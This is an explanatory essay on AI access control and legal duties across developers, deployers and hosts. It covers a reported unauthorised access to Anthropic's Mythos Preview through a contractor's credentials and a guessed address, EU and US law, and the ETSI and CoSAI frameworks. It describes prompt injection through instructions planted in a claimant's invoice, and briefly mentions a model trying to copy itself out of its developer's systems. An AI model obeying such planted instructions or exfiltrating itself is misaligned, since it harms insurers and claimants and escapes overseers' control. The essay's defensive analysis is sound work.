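Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview apparently failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on 7 April and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and according to The Next Web, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group had access, but the explanation of how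 it got in comes largely from one person.

According to that account, a member of the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the contractor evaluates Anthropic's models and that the group got in with this member's credentials. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg as saying that the group combined the member's access with common internet search tools that security researchers use. The group reportedly guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Fortune (2026) traces the group's knowledge of that pattern to an earlier leak from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members were interested in unreleased models and reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking.

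Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. It did not confirm the guessed address, the contractor's role or the date. Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the vendor's identity and the full scope of the access remained unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

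If the press account is right, authorisation failed. The worker had genuine credentials, so the login may have worked as intended. But a system should then have checked whether the account was allowed to use this model, and either it didn't or the permissions were wrong. Keeping the address secret could not replace that check, because the group only had to guess the address.

Anthropic and the vendor each had some control over who could use Mythos. Anthropic chose to make the model available in the vendor's environment and could have set conditions. If the vendor administered that environment, it decided which of its workers could use which models. Nobody has publicly established who set the permissions. The Next Web calls the breach a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. That is reasonable, but Anthropic had the stronger reason to test the vendor's controls because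 it had decided that the model was too dangerous to release.

The logs may have failed too. The group had two weeks of access before Bloomberg's report, and neither company has said publicly whether it noticed. A developer can set rules for its suppliers' access controls. OpenAI, for example, requires suppliers that store its data to follow least privilege and audit access at least quarterly. But a quarterly audit could easily miss a two-week intrusion, so an alert whenever an unapproved account called the model would have been more useful.

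Vetting customers would not have stopped this group, because its members never applied to be customers. They reportedly gained access through one of the developer's contractors. A trusted access programme therefore has to apply to the developer's contractors as strictly as to the organisations on its published list.

### Contractors and customers of a vetted deployer

Deployers face the same problem. Suppose the insurer has Red Team Access and hires an outside firm to test its claims application. If the insurer lent the firm a login, a company Anthropic hadn't vetted would be using the model. Anthropic therefore asks the testing firm to apply for itself, and the insurer authorises the test. The insurer can add its own staff to its Red Team Access later, but only people on the team it named in its application.

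Vetted companies may use the model on their own code and systems, but they need separate approval for each service they offer to others. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the company's staff use the model for a customer, review the results and hand over a finished report. The customer never types a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for any that let customers direct the model. A company that serves customers without approval may lose its place in the programme.

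These rules affect how a deployer organises its accounts. If the insurer's security team and its claims assistant both use Anthropic's API, the insurer should put them in separate workspaces and turn on the extra capability only for the security team. It could not do this on Anthropic's Team plan, where access applies to every user.

OpenAI is stricter about outsiders. It allows no customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval and directs companies that want it to a separate partner programme. Its participant agreement, written under the programme's earlier name, limits access to the customer's own personnel, makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials, and requires it to report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the agreement and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must cover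 the cost, without the usual limit on its liability.

So a vetted deployer has to do some vetting of its own, including of contractors who may have company email addresses.

### Does vetting favour large companies?

Critics of letting developers choose have a good case in the first list of Glasswing partners. JPMorganChase was the only bank named, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Smaller banks had no access, and the programme's confidentiality rules limited what partners could tell them. In May, Anthropic loosened these rules amid pressure from lawmakers. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had adapted the rules as the programme matured (Quartz, 2026).

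There is a reasonable argument for starting with large software makers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every small bank that installs the update. Anthropic reported that by June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. But this helps a small organisation only with software it shares with the partners. The insurer wrote its own claims application, so no partner has any reason to examine it.

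Anthropic has since greatly widened access. A small company can apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plans could scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

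The objection is therefore weaker for defensive work than it was in April, but it still applies to offensive testing. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and have at least two certified testers. Someone who works alone cannot meet the second requirement, however skilled they are. Security rules are also harder on small teams. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that OpenAI's hardware-key rule prevents customers from fully automating some of their work.

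### Who decides who may defend themselves?

A fairer list would still leave the choice with a private company. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. These companies may turn down an organisation that has done nothing wrong. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

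These are legitimate concerns, since a government could force an honest security firm to share its access. But a hospital in the same country would have the same trouble getting approval, and it may need protection from that government. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days and keep using Anthropic's public models. The programme's terms do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

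In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the vetting to banks' checks on their customers. Both establish who the customer is and apply extra scrutiny to risky activity. But banks follow rules written by lawmakers and regulators, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own.

Developers may also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, while independent security companies cannot yet get approval under the verification programme for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic has a safety reason for this rule, since customers can misuse the model more easily when they can direct it more freely. It is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products. But it still decides which of its potential competitors may use its best model,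 and an outside reviewer would make those decisions easier to trust.

Giving the choice to a government would not remove the problem, because a defender could still lose a tool through a decision that neither it nor the developer made. The US government used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, so a power company outside the US needs approval from US officials to get it.

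This is a case for developers to publish their criteria, give reasons for each refusal and have somebody independent hear complaints. It is not a good case for selling to everyone, which would arm attackers along with defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish many of their criteria.

### What happens when other models catch up?

Vetting works only while applicants can't get the same capability elsewhere. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". They add that restricted models can leak and that others can build their own versions. An attacker with a comparable open-weight model doesn't need the developer's approval, and nobody can recall the copy.

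Anthropic largely accepts the premise. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. That period is now beginning. Anthropic replies that a temporary restriction gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. The count of 10,000 flaws therefore does not measure how much safer anyone has become. If a partner finds a flaw in May but has not fixed it by the time a comparable open-weight model appears, the partner has gained nothing from the head start on that flaw. The same is true of a hospital that has not installed the fix by then.

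Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own hacking agents, keep them inside audited test environments and use what they learn to train purely defensive agents. They do not conclude that developers should release everything, and their plan still depends on someone controlling who may use the most dangerous version.

Restrictions on a model also don't have to be permanent. OpenAI already gives Blue customers fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but requires Red approval for the same treatment on GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can keep relaxing its rules as comparable models spread. Once anyone can download an equivalent, refusing the older model to a small bank deprives the bank without keeping the capability from attackers.

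## What does the law require of each party?

The law largely lets developers write their own rules for vetting customers. It regulates more closely how developers guard their models and how deployers handle data. The broadest law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act places most of its security duties on the company that supplies an AI system, and mainly requires the company that uses the system to follow the supplier's instructions.

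### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The Act calls the supplier a "provider" if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has another company do so, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. An insurer that buys a finished claims assistant is therefore only a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that putting a system into service can include supplying it "for own use". An insurer that writes its own application on a developer's API is therefore probably both the provider and the deployer of that application, while the developer is the provider of the underlying model. The Act has no separate role for the host.

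Most of the security duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. For insurers, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance (PensionsEurope, 2026), so it does not include settling claims. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category, and William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that they exclude systems used solely for claims management. The draft is not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines* (2026).

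The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 falls under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early, and it might discourage them from redesigning a weak product later, because the redesign could bring the whole system under the rules.

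### What the provider must build and disclose

Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems with an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and maintain it for as long as the systems are in use. The systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article lists attacks that providers may need to address, including tampering with training data, theft of confidential information and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

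The general wording seems to cover prompt injection, although the list does not mention it. A claimant who hides an instruction in an invoice is an unauthorised third party trying to alter the assistant's output. "Appropriate" could reasonably mean that a provider must not rely on the model alone when an ordinary check, such as separate approval for payments, would limit the damage. It cannot mean immune, since some attacks succeeded against every model in Gray Swan's public contest.

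Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Useful instructions for a pricing tool might give the share of planted commands that succeeded in testing, warn that the share rises when the tool reads letters from outsiders, and tell the deployer not to let the tool change policies. A promise of "industry-leading security" would not help the deployer decide what precautions to take.

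Providers must also build in some of the controls that deployers use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

The AI Act does not specify what kind of login providers must build, but another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is more specific about access control. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, though generally not services that customers only use online. It requires products to have a "secure by default configuration" and to guard against unauthorised access by means such as authentication and access management. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions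 as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act.

### The draft standard

"Appropriate" is hard to test, so the Commission asked the European standards bodies to turn Article 15 into more detailed requirements. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the resulting draft, prEN 18282. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, providers that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

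The draft covers five families of attack: poisoned data, poisoned models, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each family, it sets out measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, resolve the damage, and control what remains. It has a separate clause on generative models, defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and counts extracting a system prompt as an attack on confidentiality. Its testing rules cover how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

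The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity on the grounds that other standards and established practices already cover it. It therefore omits most of the controls that stop a thief from using a stolen password. A provider could follow every clause on poisoned data and misleading inputs and still sell a product in which all users share one login. That product might well breach Article 15, but checking it against this standard would not reveal the problem. ETSI's standard covers deployers too, but it is voluntary.

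Providers can't yet rely on prEN 18282. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the page for the draft from the German standards body DIN, lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, and the draft carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. Late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first of the new dates is about a year away, so providers may again have to design their systems before they know the standard's final text.

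### What the deployer must do

The deployer's main duties are in *Article 26* of the AI Act, which the Commission reproduces on its AI Act Service Desk. A deployer of a high-risk system must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use it according to the instructions. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and it must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their industry's governance rules.

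The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, and the provider must do the same for logs under its control. If a cloud host holds the only logs and neither company has arranged to control them, neither duty requires the host to keep them.

Article 26 does not mention passwords, roles or file permissions, so it requires access control largely by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If a pricing tool's instructions call for a second proof of identity at sign-in, an insurer that skips it breaches the Act. If the instructions do not mention accounts, the insurer could make all 400 handlers administrators without clearly breaching this article. Relying on the provider's instructions works well for advice about the model's weaknesses, but badly for deciding who may open which file.

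### The largest general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as a possible source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on them. These rules have applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses a model in a high-risk system. Article 55 requires a model's provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

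A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the code calls for developers to set security goals based on foreseeable threats. They protect the model's weights with access controls, encryption and hardened interfaces, guard against insiders, and test these defences through independent reviews and simulated attacks. The code also covers a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

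The code covers unauthorised copying of a model's weights until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. For models that remain closed, the code's safety measures include restricting who may use a capability and releasing it in stages. The trusted access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI do both, so a developer may be able to count such a programme towards its legal duties.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must also give companies that build on it a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty underspecified. A developer might report strong results and add a few broad warnings, and the Act gives its customers little power to demand more. An application builder then cannot warn the insurer about a flaw that the developer never disclosed.

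### How large is the gap for deployers?

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that deployers of high-risk systems have no cybersecurity duty to protect the underlying model from theft, and the text of Article 26 supports this. But how much this gap matters depends on how the deployer gets the model. It matters little if the deployer never holds the weights, or holds open weights that anyone can download.

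The gap matters when a customer runs a closed model on its own servers. Article 55 does not limit the developer's duty to its own buildings, so the developer may have to require good security in its contract with the customer. If an engineer at the customer copied the weights, the developer could sue for breach of contract, but a regulator would have no obvious case against the customer under Article 26. Military and intelligence agencies, which are among the most likely to want this arrangement, fall outside the Act when they use a system exclusively for defence or national security.

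More broadly, Gardhouse and colleagues call it "concerning" that the Act requires comparatively little of deployers. A deployer decides which tools an agent gets, what permissions it has and where it runs, and so may have more control over the agent's behaviour than anyone else. Yet the Act's main risk-management duty falls on providers and covers only risks that providers can reduce through design or technical information.

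This is a fair account of the AI Act. Deployers must still take care, because Article 26 leaves their other legal duties in place and the Act as a whole does the same for data protection law. Gardhouse and colleagues recognise that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) remains the main law on personal data. For a health insurer, GDPR imposes many of the duties that Article 26 does not.

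### Personal data and important industries

GDPR applies whenever the claims assistant handles personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. It binds the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and any "processor" that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller of its claim files, and a developer or cloud host that processes them on the insurer's instructions is a processor.

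Article 32 of GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking account of the risk of unauthorised disclosure and access. They must also take steps to ensure that people working for them use personal data only as the controller has instructed. Medical files call for strong protection under this risk-based test. An insurer that left a former claims handler's account open would struggle to defend itself and could not blame the model's developer.

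Regulators enforce this duty. In 2019 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the Haga Hospital in The Hague €460,000 after dozens of employees had looked at a well-known patient's file without needing to. The regulator found that the hospital did not check its access logs often enough and did not require a second proof of identity. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000. The same duties would have applied if the employees had asked an AI assistant to summarise the file.

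Two other EU laws set cybersecurity duties for important industries. One is NIS2, a directive that member states put into effect through national law. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and digital infrastructure, including cloud companies. They must manage the risks to their networks and systems through measures that include "access control policies", supply chain security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. NIS2 therefore covers many of the hosts to which the AI Act assigns no role.

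Insurance is not on the NIS2 list of sectors, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most insurers since January 2025. DORA requires a financial company to limit access to "what is required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only". This is close to a legal rule of least privilege, and it covers software as well as files. A company that buys technology remains fully responsible for its own duties under DORA, so the insurer cannot transfer them to the assistant's supplier.

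These laws reach some deployers much further than others.

| Deployer and use | AI Act, Article 26 | GDPR, Article 32 | Industry law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurer, claims assistant | No, under the draft guidelines | Yes | DORA |
| Health insurer, pricing tool | From 2 December 2027 | Yes | DORA |
| Large hospital, high-risk diagnostic device | From 2 August 2028 | Yes | NIS2 |
| Six-person insurance broker, summaries of client letters | No | Yes | None; DORA exempts small brokers |
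| Small design studio, product images | No | Only for personal data it handles | None |

EU law leaves a gap if a small customer like the design studio leaks its API key. A thief could use the key to make abusive images, as Microsoft alleges a group did with stolen Azure keys. GDPR would offer little help because the thief never touches any personal data the studio holds. NIS2 and DORA don't cover the studio, and the AI Act doesn't require it to guard the key. Its main obligation to do so would come from its contract with the host. EU law therefore protects the data behind a model, and the systems of important companies, better than it protects the model from misuse through a small customer's leaked key.

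### The insurer as it stands

Suppose the insurer bought its claims assistant from a software company and uses it only to answer questions about claims and draft payments. The insurer is a deployer, and under the draft guidelines the assistant is not high-risk. Articles 13, 15 and 26 will therefore not apply, even after December 2027. Like all deployers, the insurer must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

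GDPR and DORA govern the insurer's access controls. They require the insurer to limit each handler's access, protect logins and choose its suppliers with care, but they do not specify how to build a permission filter or handle planted instructions. The insurer also has no right under Article 13 to a statement of how well the assistant resists attack, so it has to ask for one in the contract if it wants one.

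### After the insurer changes the system

Now suppose a manager has the assistant read customers' claims histories and suggest their health insurance premiums for next year. The insurer has changed the assistant's purpose to one on the high-risk list. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the insurer becomes the provider of that high-risk system in place of the software company, even if no one retrains the model.

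Once the high-risk rules apply, the insurer will have to meet Article 15 itself. It will need technical documentation, a quality management system and an assessment showing that the assistant complies, which the insurer can carry out internally for this kind of use. It will also still have the deployer's duties in Article 26. Before first use, it will have to assess how the assistant could affect people's fundamental rights.

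The insurer will need information that only the software company and the model's developer have. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft guidelines also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Suppliers therefore have a strong incentive to exclude these uses, because doing so properly can free them from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help.

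Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even when their weights are open. The rule gives the insurer a reason to negotiate but little leverage, because a developer that dislikes the planned use can refuse to sign. The insurer would then be responsible for securing a system it could not properly assess, and would be wise not to use it for pricing.

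A deployer can also become a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. This means a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan for in its assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Suppose the insurer buys a dedicated pricing tool that its provider assessed assuming it would read only the insurer's own records. Retraining the tool on old claims might be a substantial modification. Connecting it to the company's email might also be one, because outsiders could then send it instructions that the provider never tested it against.

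If that reading is right, a deployer can become a provider by changing what a model may access, without changing the model itself. The law is not settled on this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Meanwhile, a provider can reduce the uncertainty by covering the connections it expects customers to make in its original assessment. A deployer that adds only those connections would have a good argument that it has not become a provider.

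### The United States

American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

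The EU requires "adequate" protection, while California requires the developer to describe its approach and then follow it. A developer with a weak plan could satisfy this part of SB 53 by describing the plan honestly and following it, but the EU's AI Office could find the same protection inadequate. The word "unreleased" also excludes open-weight models once the developer has published them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised access to the weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The Mythos Preview breach apparently would not have qualified, because press accounts describe people using the model and mention neither stolen weights nor injuries.

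New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An outside audit could reveal whether a developer follows its published security practices, something readers of the framework cannot check themselves.

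None of these laws regulates an insurer merely because it rents a model. American deployers must instead follow the rules for their own industry and general data-security law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers or breaks a promise to them, and many states require reasonable protection of personal information.

A health insurer in the United States also has to follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule has long required insurers to restrict electronic health records to "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". This wording covers the claims assistant as well as the handlers. A developer or host that processes these records for the insurer generally has to follow the rule too.

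New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies is more specific about accounts than the AI Act. It requires companies to limit users' access to what their jobs require and to review access rights at least once a year. Companies must also "promptly terminate access following departures", so a New York insurer whose handler resigned on Friday could not safely leave that person's account open until the next annual review.

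## How do published frameworks divide the work, and do they agree?

The law requires the insurer to limit and withdraw access, but it rarely specifies which company in the supply chain should do what. Three voluntary frameworks are more specific. ETSI's standard sets out duties for developers and deployers, and CoSAI's framework assigns each part of an AI system to one party. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, publishes a long list of controls with separate instructions for each role. The three largely agree on the insurer's own duties, but they differ on whether two companies can hold the same duty and whether a model's developer has any part in managing access.

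### What ETSI asks of both parties

ETSI groups its provisions under 13 principles, 11 of which apply mainly to both developers and deployers. The principle on documentation applies mainly to developers, and ETSI does not specify who the one on communicating with users mainly applies to. No principle applies mainly to deployers alone. Individual provisions often apply more narrowly, as these five on access show.

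| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-1 | Developer and deployer | Evaluate their own access control and choose measures to protect APIs, models, data and pipelines |
| 5.2.2-2 | Developer that offers an API | Apply controls against attacks that come through the API |
| 5.1.2-6 | Developer and deployer | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risks |
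| 5.1.3-2 | Developer, then deployer | Pass on threats that the developer cannot resolve, first to deployers and then to users |
| 5.4.2-1 | Deployer | Log system and user actions |

Provision 5.2.2-1 binds both companies, but each is responsible only for its own access control, the developer for its API and the insurer for its claims archive. If the insurer leaves the archive open, the developer has not breached the provision.

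Under 5.1.2-6, however, both companies have a duty over the same permissions. Suppose the claims assistant can change customers' bank details, which it never needs to do. Read literally, the provision requires both the developer and the insurer to prevent this, even though the company that trained the model may not know that the insurer's payment system exists. ETSI defines "developer" broadly enough that the duty can fall on the company that built the application instead of the one that trained the model. If the insurer built the application, it holds both duties. If it bought the application, it shares them with the supplier, and the provision does not specify which of them must remove the permission.

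This overlap can help, because the insurer may catch a permission the supplier should never have included, but it can also lead each company to assume the other has checked. A company that is unsure of its role can consult a companion guide. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the guide covers cases such as a hospital chatbot and a law firm that uses an open-access model with confidential casework.

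ETSI defines no separate role for the host. It recommends only that developers and deployers who rely on cloud companies have contracts that support the standard's requirements.

### Responsible and accountable

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) requires "exactly one accountable party" for each component or activity so that responsibilities don't overlap. CoSAI argues that when several companies supply parts of a system, each can blame another after an incident, and nobody starts the repair.

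This rule depends on the difference between responsible and accountable. Both terms come from RACI charts, which record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. CoSAI uses the terms without defining them. In ordinary RACI usage, the responsible party does the work, and the accountable party makes sure someone does it properly and answers for the result. Several people can share the work, but only one should be accountable for it.

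On human override, for example, CoSAI makes the application builder responsible for building a way to stop an agent. It makes the organisation using the agent accountable for deciding when staff should stop it and for training them. If the insurer bought an assistant with a broken stop button, the supplier would have to repair it, but the insurer would still have to explain why it put the assistant into use without testing the button.

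CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) confuses "responsible" with "accountable" when it describes the framework as assigning "exactly one responsible party" to each component. For identity and access management, the framework makes the cloud or platform provider responsible and the deploying organisation accountable. The application builder and the supplier of any agent software give support, and the model provider is "Not Involved". Someone who relies on the announcement to find out who controls access could therefore pick the cloud or platform provider and overlook the deploying organisation's accountability.

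### Is the model's developer really "not involved"?

When the insurer calls a model through the developer's own API, the developer both trains and hosts the model. CoSAI counts "model API services" among platform providers, so the developer is responsible as host but not involved as trainer. ETSI's provision 5.2.2-2 is similar, since it applies to developers only if they offer an API. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore disappears if the insurer assigns duties by role instead of by company.

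The row still works badly in some cases. Suppose the insurer revokes a stolen key, but a fault on the developer's servers lets the thief keep using it. The row makes the insurer accountable for all of identity and access, including the developer's servers, which it cannot inspect. It would be fairer to treat the API's key check and the insurer's staff sign-in as separate components, with the developer accountable for the key check and the insurer for the sign-in. CoSAI's rule allows this split, but its published row does not include it.

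"Not Involved" is also wrong for a trusted access programme. Anthropic, for example, decides which organisations qualify for its most capable hacking models, even when they use those models through Amazon's cloud service. The label fits open-weight models much better.

### Testing the rule on prompt injection

CoSAI illustrates its rule with the case from the first section, in which an injected prompt makes a chatbot expose personal data. The case has four accountable parties, which is consistent with the one-party rule because each answers for a different component. This division is useful because the model's developer can't avoid fixing the model by pointing out that the application had poor data controls.

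The boundaries between the components are less clear. CoSAI makes the application builder accountable for data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data, and the deployer accountable for "defining which data the chatbot could access". Suppose a supplier connects the claims assistant to the whole archive because the insurer hasn't provided a list of permitted files. The supplier can blame the insurer for not providing the list, and the insurer can say the supplier should have asked for it before connecting anything.

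The framework's tables don't resolve this dispute. The deploying organisation is accountable for identity and access management, but the application builder is accountable for "AI Plugins & Data Connections". The service account that opens the archive is both an identity and part of a data connection, so the insurer and its supplier would have to decide between themselves which row applies.

CoSAI returns to prompt injection in an appendix, with a table of who is responsible for each kind of text that reaches the model. The customer is always responsible for what its users type, and the model provider for the model's built-in safety instructions. Responsibility for documents that the application retrieves depends on how the customer gets the model. The customer is responsible if it runs everything on rented infrastructure, and the application builder is responsible if the customer uses a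 finished product. On a managed platform, the category closest to the insurer's API route, the table lists responsibility as "Shared".

An instruction planted in a claimant's invoice would reach the model through one of these retrieved documents. CoSAI therefore does not apply its rule of one accountable party to the text that carries an indirect attack. Its table of evidence also lists two accountable parties for three of the framework's five layers. The insurer could resolve this by dividing the work further, making itself accountable for which documents its search returns and what the assistant can do after reading them, and leaving the developer accountable for how well the model resists the instructions inside them.

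### A matrix that supports both sides

The framework also has a summary matrix, the part a busy manager is most likely to use. It divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model) and covers four ways of buying one, from a finished application to bare infrastructure. Each of the 20 combinations has one label for the customer and another for the provider.

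According to the legend, "Customer-owned" means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. "Provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls. A layer cannot fit both descriptions, but CoSAI labels all 20 combinations "Provider-managed" for the provider and seven of them "Customer-owned" for the customer. It labels another 11 "Shared" for the customer.

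The contradiction is worst for a company that rents bare servers to run an open-weight model, because every layer has both labels. If an attacker exploited a missing guardrail, the company and the cloud host could each cite the matrix to blame the other.

More detailed tables in the appendix mostly clear this up. For the platform layer on rented infrastructure, the customer manages the operating system, the software that runs the model, the guardrails and the monitoring, while the provider manages the computers, storage and network. "Provider-managed" therefore seems to mean only that the provider manages its own part of the layer. If so, the legend is wrong, and the provider's labels add no information because they are the same everywhere. The insurer should use the appendix rather than the summary matrix when it writes its contracts.

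### How accountability moves as agents gain autonomy

CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5, using a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. As an agent becomes more independent, accountability for its behaviour moves from the people using it to the companies that built it.

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Do the work themselves, or start each action | User or deploying organisation |
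| L2–L3 | Approve the agent's plans, or supervise it as it works | Application builder |
| L4–L5 | Handle exceptions, or only review the results afterwards | Application builder and supplier of the agent platform, together |

This shift makes sense because a handler who starts every step can see what is happening, while one who approves a finished plan relies on the approval screen being accurate. A manager who reads a report the next morning relies entirely on limits somebody else built.

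The claims assistant is at about L2, because a handler confirms each payment before the system makes it. If the insurer bought the application, the supplier is accountable for making that approval step work. If the insurer wrote it, accountability stays within the company but may move from the claims department to the software team. An assistant that sorts letters overnight without supervision would be closer to L4.

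At L4 and L5, CoSAI describes accountability as "shared", so the one-party rule does not hold for the agents that can act most freely. Its announcement gives the example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The platform supplier is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application builder is responsible for the guardrails, and the firm is accountable for the business rules. If the agent accepts terms that nobody authorised, CoSAI says the firm should have settled who owns that failure before deploying the agent, but does not name an owner itself.

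The scale could also reward a deployer for taking more risk. If the insurer removed the confirmation screen to save time, the assistant would move up the scale, and the insurer could argue that its supplier was now accountable for bad payments. CoSAI largely prevents this by keeping the deployer accountable for the boundaries of the agent's work, the rules for escalating problems and the ability to intervene. The insurer would then be accountable for removing the screen, and the supplier would be accountable if the agent ignored a payment limit that the application was supposed to enforce.

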